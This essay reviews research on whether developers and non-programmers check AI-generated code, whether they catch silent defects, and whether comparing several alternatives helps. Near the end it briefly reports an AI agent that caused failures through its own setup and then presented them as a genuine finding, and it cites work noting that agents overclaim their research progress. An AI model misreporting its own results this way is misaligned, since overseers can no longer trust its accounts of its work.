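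The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. Perhaps their employers have safeguards that make individual approvals less important, but the survey gives little support to the idea that people automatically check more when more is at stake.

### More checking, or just less writing

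If developers stay in control, their working day should change as AI writes more of the code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They asked how the engineers spent their time, not how much they trusted the tools. Most (82%) reported spending less time writing code, and the balance of their work shifted modestly from creating code to verifying it. They call the work of directing, evaluating and correcting AI output "supervisory engineering work".

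Spending a greater share of time on checking is consistent with developers staying in control, but it doesn't have to mean more checking. Suppose an engineer used to write code for six hours and check it for two, and now writes for two and checks for two. Checking has gone from a quarter of the work to half, but it still takes two hours. If the AI also produces three times as much code, each line gets a third of the checking time it used to.

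### Saying and doing

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and developers can misjudge their own work. Huang and colleagues cite a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, 75% of whom said they read every line of AI-generated code. The same developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. This doesn't mean they were also wrong about reading the code, but professionals would like to believe that they read every line.

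The 13 observed developers are better evidence, since researchers saw what they did. But the developers knew that two researchers were watching, and they were explaining their work aloud, so accepting a large change unread would have been embarrassing. The researchers recruited twelve of them through their own contacts. A 45-minute session also can't show how developers behave late on a Friday, or after an agent has been right 50 times in a row.

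It is hard to tell which way the surveys are biased. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users interested in AI projects, and 249 replied. If even enthusiasts insist on control, other professionals may be at least as careful. But people who use agents in a disciplined way may be more eager to describe it than people who accept whatever the agents produce. Stack Overflow's respondents also chose to take part, mostly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The results may therefore not represent developers in general.

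Evidence from records of real work is mixed. In the open-source agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers interrupted or pushed back on half of all prompts, which is evidence against blind acceptance. But the professional streamers in Chou and colleagues' study ranged from careful readers to one who never read any code, so professionals evidently don't always check the output.

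Researchers could directly compare what developers say they check with what they actually check by recording their screens for several weeks, with their consent, and asking them each Friday what they had checked. The recordings would show whether developers had opened the diffs they remembered reading, and for how long. They would not show whether the developers would have noticed a fault in those diffs, which depends partly on skill.

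### Control without a second version

A developer may read every line of an agent's code and still never compare it with an alternative. The developers Huang and colleagues observed mostly checked the agent's work against a plan, but a different plan might have been better.

Using several agents doesn't necessarily change this. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 99 respondents mentioned using more than one, mainly to work on different tasks at once or to combine different tools' strengths. Neither purpose requires two agents to solve the same problem in different ways. Only seven people said agents were good for exploring alternatives or experimenting.

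Professionals may compare options before any code exists, as some of the product team members interviewed by Li and colleagues did. Developers in both parts of Huang and colleagues' study used agents to brainstorm, and one asked the agent to challenge what he was proposing. A professional who has already weighed three designs in conversation has good reason to build only one.

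## Do people notice when the generated code is wrong?

A developer who reads every line of the salon's booking code can still miss the double-booking fault, and so can an owner who clicks through the page before publishing it. How often this happens matters because accepting the first adequate result is sensible only if people can tell when a result is inadequate. Similarly, professionals who check everything are in control only if their checks find the faults.

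Anybody will notice a calendar that doesn't load, so the harder question is whether people notice defects that cause no visible failure. Some researchers have people write code with an assistant, then check the code for defects they left in. Others plant a defect and observe what people do.

### Secure code with a 2022 assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran the best-known experiment of the first kind. They gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours to solve short programming tasks with security risks that introductory courses cover. Chance decided who worked with an AI assistant (33 people) and who worked without one (14), and everybody could search the web. The assistant ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002. The researchers dropped one task because it was too vague, which left five:

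| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks. In the database code, the assistant often put the student's name directly into a command, so an attacker could enter their own command instead of a name.

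The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The smaller group had only 14 people, so one person changes its result by seven percentage points. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant left the database open to this attack, against 7% of those without. But the results table gives 21% for the second group, and the difference between 36% and 21% could easily be due to chance. When the researchers controlled for experience and combined all five tasks, the effect of having the assistant just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for multiple tests.

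On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the 2.0 average may come from only two people.

People who trusted the assistant more also wrote less secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for the four with secure answers. Trust may have led people to check less. But someone who already knew how attackers escape from a folder would have noticed the assistant's mistake and trusted it less as a result.

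One participant tested the assistant's code and still missed a security fault. The code was meant to sign a message but lacked a line that loads a library. The participant worked this out from the error message, added the line, wrote tests that passed and submitted the answer. The tests checked whether the signing worked, but not whether it was secure.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C over two weeks, and half of the students had suggestions from a weaker OpenAI model. The researchers concluded that students with suggestions made severe security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% above the others' (p = 0.04). When they counted only functions that passed the basic tests, this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

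Students who were given the model's suggestions wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the faults, so a line from the model was about as risky as a line from a student. The students still let faults from the suggestions into their programs. One common fault was keeping a reference to an item's name that another part of the program might already have deleted. It ended up in the work of 24 of the 29 students with suggestions, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion.

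Both models are older than ChatGPT and could only continue the text they were given. The two experiments therefore provide little evidence about how secure an agent's code is today, though their findings about people may be less outdated.

### The same blind spot without AI

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the main comparison with more people and newer tools. They paid 159 developers to build the login and link-saving parts of a web application in their usual programming environment. Some used no AI, some used the free version of Google's Gemini and some used the paid version. The security of the code didn't differ significantly between the groups, though developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The study should have been large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of AI, but it could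 have missed a small one.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) also asked 44 professional developers whether they thought their code was secure. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with that user's permission.

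Copilot helped people get working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. But nobody's code was fully secure on either task, with or without Copilot, and few people knew. On the connection task, one of the 22 developers with Copilot said their solution was insecure, as did three of the 22 without it. On the Gmail task, two developers with Copilot and five without it said their solution was insecure. The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these answers.

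These figures somewhat exaggerate how unaware people were. The researchers counted developers as noticing the problem only if they disagreed that they had solved the task securely, so a neutral answer counted as a failure to notice. They also classed a solution as insecure if even one safeguard was missing. Even so, the results suggest that overconfidence about security predates AI. Agents write far more code than developers do, and a developer who can't see a security flaw in their own code probably won't see one in an agent's code either.

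Security holes are still common in code from newer tools. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes a benchmark that attacks complete server programs written by AI. The attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that worked correctly. In another benchmark, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the risk.

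### An experiment with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people miss a silent defect. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six functions, apparently for a gym's software, including one that merges class times and one that adds up members' charges.

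The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. To move on, they had to run a set of automatic checks and pass them all. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The six tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The order varied between participants. In a visible failure, the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before they started the second round.

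Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Average confidence hardly differed between resolved and unresolved tasks (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round), and learning their first-round results made participants only slightly less confident in the second.

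Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after they had found it, so the difference doesn't show that people would find more defects if they slowed down.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who resolved only one of the two silent defects rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on that one. People seem to have had some sense of how hard they had looked, but it barely affected how sure they were of the result.

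### Where the checking broke down

One function had to calculate what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds, treating them like cancellations. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the total should have been zero, but the program still showed $40.

Neither running the example supplied with the task nor asking the agent to check its work would necessarily reveal the fault. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the program handled cancellations correctly. To find and fix the fault by testing, a participant had to think of trying a refund, notice the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code closely could also reveal the fault.

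The researchers traced how far people got in all 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The 43 failures divide up like this:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
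| Recognised the fault, but didn't repair it successfully | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the compulsory checks, so outright neglect was rare. In more than half of the failures, people checked the code without looking for a particular fault, such as by rerunning the example or asking the agent whether the code was right. One participant said that when the tests and the compulsory checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

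This also explains the improvement in the second round. About 92% of people checked in each round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second, up from 31% in the first. Their checks were better aimed, and they understood the results better. They may also have become suspicious. One participant who had failed a task in the first round thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and looked harder after that.

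The results weaken a simple defence of stopping early. At the study's overall success rate of 39%, the check in the earlier example would be worth only about 23 minutes of the owner's time instead of 36, which on its own is a reason to check less. But trying one refund takes perhaps a minute and reliably exposes the fault, so choosing a better check would help far more than doing less of a poor one.

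### Skill, and the effect of a recent failure

Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, compared with 39.1% for self-described intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One more success would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. The trend fits the view that skilled developers have more control over an agent's work, but even the advanced group left about two in five defects unresolved.

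People who often delegated whole tasks to AI agents were no more thorough and resolved no more defects than people who seldom did. Using an agent every day may teach people how to get results from it but not where its code tends to fail, particularly if nobody tells them about the faults they missed.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in only 1 of 11 (9.1%). A single success might have been enough to restore their trust.

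Eleven tasks by six people are weak evidence for that conclusion. All six also met the silent defect in the last task of a round, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The difference remained after the researchers tried to adjust for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Across all task orders, people resolved about two in five silent defects, whether the visible failure came before or after.

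### Why confidence is a poor guide

Programmers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy in a larger experiment that didn't ask them to repair code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in order. Some software researchers hope people will review these short statements instead of whole programs.

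Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so the acceptance rates defined earlier were *r* = 0.74 and *w* = 0.51. About half of the assertions were incorrect, so roughly 41% of the ones participants accepted were incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

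In one example, a function had to return the items that two lists share, without duplicates. The faulty assertion would reject a correct answer if the first list contained the same item twice. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed the error. Of those who saw the correct version, 92% judged it correctly.

People took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Since nobody had to fix anything, the difference supports the idea that finding a fault takes longer than overlooking it. When an explanatory comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were more confident than when there was no comment, and less accurate than when the comment was exact.

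Programming experience didn't predict accuracy here, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, possibly because the tasks differed. An experienced programmer may know that refunds often cause trouble, but that knowledge doesn't help much with an unfamiliar line of logic.

Confidence might be an unreliable sign that code is correct because it depends on the faults people have noticed. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students judged 962 AI outputs and called 82.2% of them perfect. When a student saw minor flaws in an output, their confidence in their own evaluation fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The students' judgments may have been wrong, so these figures don't show how good the outputs were. But if only the flaws people notice lower their confidence, they will feel as sure about code with a hidden defect as they would about correct code.

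*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* found that researchers with less than about four years of programming experience were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience were more confident in themselves. Beginners may be right that the AI programs better than they do, but that doesn't help them find its mistakes.

### Security as something to check later

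For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them build or debug something with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose a task close to their normal work, and the instructions didn't mention security.

Many of the 14 participants described AI as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, and they could name common kinds of attack. Yet according to the paper's main results, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though one passage implies that two did. They left security for the review stage, but twelve either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained weaknesses.

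Two engineers did better. One, who was building a feature that lets users edit their profiles, noticed that the program took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other fixed the original problem, then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI's answer mentioned that attackers could flood the system with requests, which the engineer hadn't considered.

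The first of the two programmers who found a problem had about two years of experience and noticed a flaw that more senior colleagues missed. Whether people entered the profession before or after AI tools became common didn't predict who would find a problem. Two successes are probably too few to reveal such a pattern, but they suggest that knowing about a specific risk, or having a habit of asking questions, matters more than years of experience.

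Mousavi and colleagues saw much the same. They told all 44 developers that they would evaluate the security of the code, but only two deliberately raised security in their prompts. Five others mentioned it only because they had copied the wording of the task. So people may know about security, and know that it counts, and still not ask for it.

### From planted faults to ordinary work

Laboratory tasks may make people look more careless than they are, because mistakes on a fictional project don't lose anyone money or a job. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if it mattered. An engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study was satisfied with the result for the study but added that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be." Professionals also know their own systems, and may have colleagues and automatic tests to catch what they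 miss.

But in other ways the laboratory makes checking easier. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, had just heard that the automatic checks were incomplete, and had a full list of requirements for one short function. A salon owner checking an entire program has no such list. Participants also met a silent defect in one task out of three, which gave them more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent has worked well for a month. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user told the researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

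The 39% success rate therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. It also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund fault, but only one of 12 resolved a fault that merged back-to-back classes into a single block. The second fault would matter to a salon, where one appointment often starts as the previous one ends.

People also missed faults that researchers hadn't planted, so planting can't explain the whole result. In the studies by Perry, Mousavi and Bappy and their colleagues, the weaknesses came from the AI or from the participants themselves. Most were security weaknesses, which seldom show up in normal use, so the evidence is strongest for the faults that are hardest to notice by running a program.

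In ordinary work, people also have longer to notice errors in the code. A salon will learn that its booking page allows double bookings when two customers arrive for the same appointment. But if the page lets strangers read customers' phone numbers, the owner may never find out, and will go on thinking that the first version was good enough.

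## Does comparing alternatives produce better software?

The salon owner might have avoided the first booking page's faults by asking for a second page. If only one of the two lets strangers read customers' phone numbers, an owner who tries both might choose the safe one. But both pages may have the same flaw, or the owner may pick the unsafe page because it looks nicer. If both work, one may still suit the salon better. Comparing alternatives could therefore help people avoid faults or find a better fit, but only if they can tell which one is better.

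### Thirty-three people and a banner advertisement

In the best-known experiment on this question, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, 2010) asked 33 people to design a web banner advertisement for a student-led design magazine. Most were students, and none was a professional designer. Everyone made five prototypes, with ten minutes for each, and then a final advertisement.

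The two groups differed only in when they got feedback. The serial group got comments on each prototype before starting the next. The parallel group made three prototypes, got comments on all three, made two more, got comments on those and then made the final version. An experimenter chose three comments for each prototype from a list of about 50 that professionals had written.

Dow and colleagues then ran all the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's advertisements drew 445.0 clicks per million showings, and the serial group's drew 397.9. Seven judges, who didn't know which group had made each advertisement, rated the parallel group's 24.4 out of 50 on average and the serial group's 21.7.

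The statistics barely support these differences. The whole campaign produced 501 clicks, and if every showing counts as an independent trial, a gap this size in click rates would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers' own test, which compared the advertisements' click rates, narrowly reached significance. MySpace showed successful advertisements more often, so the fairest comparison is the first five days, when both groups' work appeared about equally often. The parallel group's lead of 44 clicks to 26 in that period is better evidence, though one or two popular banners could account for much of it. Design experience affected the judges' ratings more than the order of feedback did (25.7 points with experience, 21.0 without).

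It isn't clear why the parallel method would help. Independent raters found that people in the parallel group made more varied prototypes, but variety didn't predict how many clicks or points the final advertisement got. Dow and colleagues suggest that reading comments on several designs side by side taught people which choices mattered. Morale may also have contributed, since eight of the 17 people in the serial group took the comments as negative and nobody in the parallel group did. One person in the serial group said they looked for a good idea and then improved it, so they "pretty much stuck with the same idea".

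### From advertisements to programs

Both groups in this experiment made six advertisements, so nobody stopped at the first result. The serial group resembles an owner who keeps revising a page, not one who publishes the first version. The parallel group also revised its work. The experiment is therefore evidence for delaying feedback until there are several designs to discuss, but it doesn't measure what people lose by making only one.

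The designers also learned by making each banner themselves, and professionals commented on every one. A salon owner who gets three pages from an agent hasn't made any of them and may have nobody to ask for feedback.

Advertisements are also easier to judge than software, because everything that matters about a banner is visible, while a booking page can look better than the alternative and still double-book customers. Even for banners, the ranking depended on the measure. Two banners from the serial group had the third and fourth highest click rates, though the judges ranked them 25th and 32nd out of 33 and one didn't mention the magazine.

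*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports a similar result from an engineering experiment, in which making prototypes in parallel led to more successful designs and a wider search for solutions. In a survey afterwards, the participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits. If the same is true of programming, people could benefit from comparing alternatives and still see no reason to do it again.

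### What three attempts are worth

Suppose an agent builds a correct page with probability 0.6, and the owner asks for three versions. If the attempts are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one is correct with probability 0.936.

An owner who picks at random gains nothing from this, because each page still has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the owner can find a right page 80% of the time when there is one, their chance of picking a right page rises to 0.936 × 0.8, or about 0.75.

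Reaching that 80% takes less skill than it sounds, because two or three of the pages are often right. An owner who picks at random gets a right one in 0.6 / 0.936 = 64% of the cases where one exists. An owner who does worse than that, perhaps because the faulty pages look more polished, would do better to keep the first page.

In practice, an owner may test the pages one at a time and keep the first that seems sound. Suppose this owner never rejects a sound page and catches 40% of faulty ones, which is about how often Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved silent defects. Of the pages that pass, the share that is really right is

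0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.714.

With three pages available, the owner gets a correct one about 71% of the time. A hundred pages would hardly help, because the owner stops at the first page that seems fine. Doubling the catch rate to 80% would raise that figure to 85% with the same three pages. A better test can therefore improve correctness far more than a longer list of candidates.

Comparing alternatives can also help the owner see what to test. If one page offers a 10:30 appointment straight after a 10:00 one and another doesn't, the owner learns that back-to-back bookings need checking, which they might not have thought of with only one page. Perhaps one page is faulty, or perhaps the request left out how much time the stylist needs between customers. This works only if the pages differ and the owner happens to try a booking that reveals the difference.

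The gain in fit from comparing working pages depends on how much they vary. If each page is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 on how well it suits the salon, a single page averages 50 and the best of three averages 75. If the scores range only from 40 to 60, the best of three averages 55. Picking the best fit may be easier than finding a hidden fault, since the owner knows the salon's customers and can see how each page takes bookings.

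### When all the attempts share a mistake

Three pages generated by the same model from the same request are likely to share faults. If the owner forgot to mention that some stylists work only on Saturdays, all three pages may list them as available every day. A fault that the model tends to produce may also appear in all three.

The table below shows how much this matters. In every row, each attempt is right 60% of the time. In the middle row, all three attempts fail together on 30% of tasks. On the rest, each is right with probability 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857, independently of the others. The columns differ in how many faulty programs the person catches, and the person never rejects a correct one.

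| How the three attempts are related | Picks blindly | Catches 40% of faulty programs | Catches every faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 71% | 94% |
| All fail together on 30% of tasks | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| All right or all wrong together | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For someone with an ordinary ability to spot faults, most of the benefit is gone by the middle row. Even someone who catches every fault can't get above 70%, because none of the alternatives is correct on the other tasks.

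Switching to another model might make the attempts more independent, but different tools can leave out the same things. Four of the five tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested ignored nearly all the design principles implied by the requests. A business owner who compared booking apps from those four might find that the colour schemes differ but none of the apps lets users undo a booking.

Agreement between attempts is a poor substitute for checking them. If three independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, the probability that at least two are right is 0.648, so going with the majority adds less than five percentage points. If each is right only 40% of the time, that probability falls to 0.352, which is worse than taking the first attempt. Agreement is even more misleading when attempts share mistakes, as with the Copilot user who trusted a method because all the suggestions called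 it.

### Twenty programmers with and without an assistant

Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, measured both how good programs were and how much they differed. They gave 20 students with at least three years of programming experience four tasks each. The students could use GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4.1, for two tasks and worked without AI on the other two. In each pair, one task required an algorithm that met time or memory limits, and the other required the design of an application or feature.

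Two raters judged whether the main idea behind each of the 80 solutions would work, even if the code didn't run:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Copilot | 32 of 40 | 1 | 7 | 35 |
| Without AI | 18 of 40 | 11 | 11 | 19 |

The assistant helped a good deal, but the comparison overstates its benefit because the students working without AI also had no web access or documentation, which programmers relied on long before Copilot. Saghi and colleagues say that many partly correct solutions came from people who understood the problem but couldn't remember the syntax or library they needed. Correct and partly correct solutions together total 33 with the assistant and 29 without it, a much smaller gap than for correct solutions alone.

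The researchers then used an AI model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, much as Boussioux and colleagues did with screenshots of websites. They left out incorrect solutions and measured the distance between the remaining solutions to the same question. With the assistant, solutions to the algorithmic tasks were 44.9% closer together (p = 0.005). Solutions to the design tasks were 15.0% further apart, but this could easily be chance, and the direction varied across the four questions.

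The 44.9% figure is based on very few programs. The tasks were assigned at random, and only two of the four algorithmic questions had enough solutions written with and without the assistant to compare. The paper's count of distinct ideas per person implies that two students answered one of those questions with the assistant and six answered the other. The average distance with the assistant for the first question therefore comes from a single pair of programs. The researchers got the same result when they varied their analysis, but that doesn't make up for the small sample.

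The narrowing is also not necessarily a loss. When a task needs a fast algorithm, there may be only one or two good ones, and a student who would otherwise have invented a clumsy method benefits from getting a standard one. The number of distinct ideas was nearly the same with and without the assistant, at about 18 to 20. Still, the result suggests that asking the same assistant for another algorithm may often produce one very similar to the first.

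This matters less for the salon owner, whose request is more like the design tasks. On those tasks, the assistant's solutions were no more alike than the students' own, which suggests that AI doesn't always push people towards one design. But these were short Python exercises, and the measure compared code, so it may have missed cases where differently written programs offered the user much the same thing.

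### Who kept the ideas

Students spent less time coming up with ideas when they had the assistant. Without it, seven of the 20 considered several algorithms before choosing one. When they had the assistant, three of those seven gave it the whole problem statement instead of comparing algorithms, though the tasks weren't the same. One student who otherwise felt capable of thinking the problem through said that with an AI "there is a pressure to just give up and ask for an answer".

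Saghi and colleagues sorted the students by which parts of the work they kept. They also counted moments of insight, but only those that both the researcher and the student agreed had happened.

| Way of working | Students | Moments of insight with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Implementer": the student has the idea, the AI writes the code | 8 | 49 |
| "Verifier": the student writes the solution, the AI helps test and debug it | 4 | At least 16 |
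| "Brainstormer": the AI supplies the idea and the code, the student checks them | 3 | 4 |
| "Copilot": the student relies on the AI throughout | 5 | 7 |

Students who used the AI to carry out their own ideas had about six moments of insight each, while those who let it supply the ideas had between one and two. The first group also had the highest rate of unique ideas, at 0.72, compared with 0.66 for those who relied on the AI throughout and 0.42 for the "brainstormers". The difference between 0.72 and 0.66 is too small to mean much with so few students.

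These figures don't show that keeping the ideas leads to better programs. Students chose how to work, and some relied on the AI throughout because they were struggling. The paper compares the length and structure of the code across the four ways of working, but not how often it was correct. An insight may also be a poor sign of quality, since someone can have one while fixing a mistake that a better plan would have avoided.

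Still, an "implementer" can compare before any code exists, by thinking of two or three approaches and giving the AI the best one. Comparing short descriptions takes less time than testing finished programs, but the descriptions may leave out important differences. For example, two plans for a booking page can sound equally good, and the difference may only become clear when someone tries to change an appointment on a phone.

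### Repairing the first program or starting again

People who seldom compare programs often put a lot of work into the first one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely each repair is to succeed. Suppose each attempt to repair a web page has a 10% chance of working, while starting again takes as long as four attempts but has a 60% chance of working. Starting again is better, because the chance that at least one of four repairs works is only 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If each repair has a 50% chance instead, repairing is better, because two attempts have a 75% chance of fixing the page and take half as long as starting again.

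The streamer V5, who pasted in 31 error messages in a row, was probably closer to the 10% case, at least by the end. A failed repair is also evidence that the person or the model has misunderstood the problem, so the next attempt usually deserves less confidence than the last. A calculation that keeps the chance at 10% throughout therefore overestimates the chance of success for someone who never starts over.

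Early language models were not very good at repairing their own programs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 programming problems and let them diagnose and fix their failed answers. Repair uses computing time that could instead produce new answers, and once the researchers accounted for this, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Repair became much more effective with better feedback from a stronger model or from people, so the main difficulty seems to have been finding out what was wrong.

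Models can also do worse when a user spreads a request over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. On six kinds of task, including writing code, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole request at once. They often guessed at missing details, produced a full answer too early and then relied on it after the user had supplied more information. The exchange-rate builder in Sarkar and Drosos's video may have run into the same problem when the program kept fetching a single date.

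The obvious remedy is to put everything learned so far into one request and give it to the model in a new conversation. The salon owner would list which stylists work only on Saturdays, the opening hours and the ban on double bookings before asking for a new page. A new conversation with only the original prompt would omit these details and probably bring back the old faults.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, and current agents can run a program, see what fails and try again many times on their own, so the 39% figure shouldn't be applied to them. But these agents can still build on an early mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models for the research group Epoch AI. It allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures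 as an important finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. Asking it to refine that report could have improved the wording while leaving the false conclusion in place.

Programmers can also find the first program hard to reject once they have it. Some of Saghi and colleagues' students asked the assistant only for ideas or an outline but got a complete solution. Several said that reshaping a nearly finished program into what they had in mind felt harder than accepting it. Starting again might have been easier than reshaping it, but they would have had to give up code that seemed almost done.

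### Letting the tool choose

A tool could do much of the work of comparing alternatives by running several agents on the same request and returning only the best result. The benefit depends on how the tool chooses, since picking at random from three agents' results is no better on average than using one agent.

Epoch AI's tests suggest that current models are better at some of these choices than others. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to Hong and colleagues, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a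 cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

In the next round, which looked at newer models, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An agent asked whether its own page is good enough may miss such shortcomings, since GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own setup for a discovery.

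In another Epoch AI experiment, agents were given thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to find a new technique for training AI models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had found. Their subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". These results are a reason not to rely solely on a model's own judgment when choosing between candidate programs. However, the research was far harder than building a booking page, and a model that misjudges its research may judge a short program well.

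When one model both builds and reviews the pages, whatever caused a fault may also keep the review from catching it. For example, a model that doesn't account for two customers booking at once when it writes a page may also miss that case when it reviews the page.

Tests that run the program are a better basis for choosing. A testing tool can try to book the same slot twice on each of three pages and reject any page that accepts both bookings, however confident the agent was. This takes seconds, so it removes much of the work that made comparison a poor use of the owner's time. But if the agents also write the tests, the tests may have the same gaps as the pages. It would be safer to base some tests on a source other than the agents, such as a busy week from the salon's old appointment book.

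Running several agents also pays off more on some tasks than on others. With three independent attempts and a perfect test, the gain over a single attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)³ − *p*,

where *p* is the chance that one attempt is right. This is largest when *p* is about 0.42, where three attempts raise the chance of success to about 0.81. When *p* is 0.95, they can add at most five percentage points. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. For work like that, a tool that runs three agents would mostly spend money on charts nobody needs.

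Tests can't always show which version is better, however. Two versions of a salon's booking page may both pass, one with a calendar and the other letting customers propose a time. A model could estimate which is better from what other businesses do, but the owner knows that half the salon's customers are regulars who always come on a Thursday and would rather send a message. If the tool shows only one version, the owner can't use that knowledge to choose between them.

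## Does reliance weaken the ability to check?

Suppose the salon's booking page has been online for a month, and the owner asks the agent to add deposits in case customers don't turn up. The new code depends on how the page stores appointments, which the owner has never looked at. The owner will therefore find the addition harder to judge than the original page and be more tempted to accept it unread, and the next request will be even harder to judge.

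This proposed cycle has three steps, each with a prediction that could turn out wrong:

- **Accepting code unread leaves people understanding less.** If chance decides who gets an AI tool, those who get it should know less afterwards about the program or the techniques in it.
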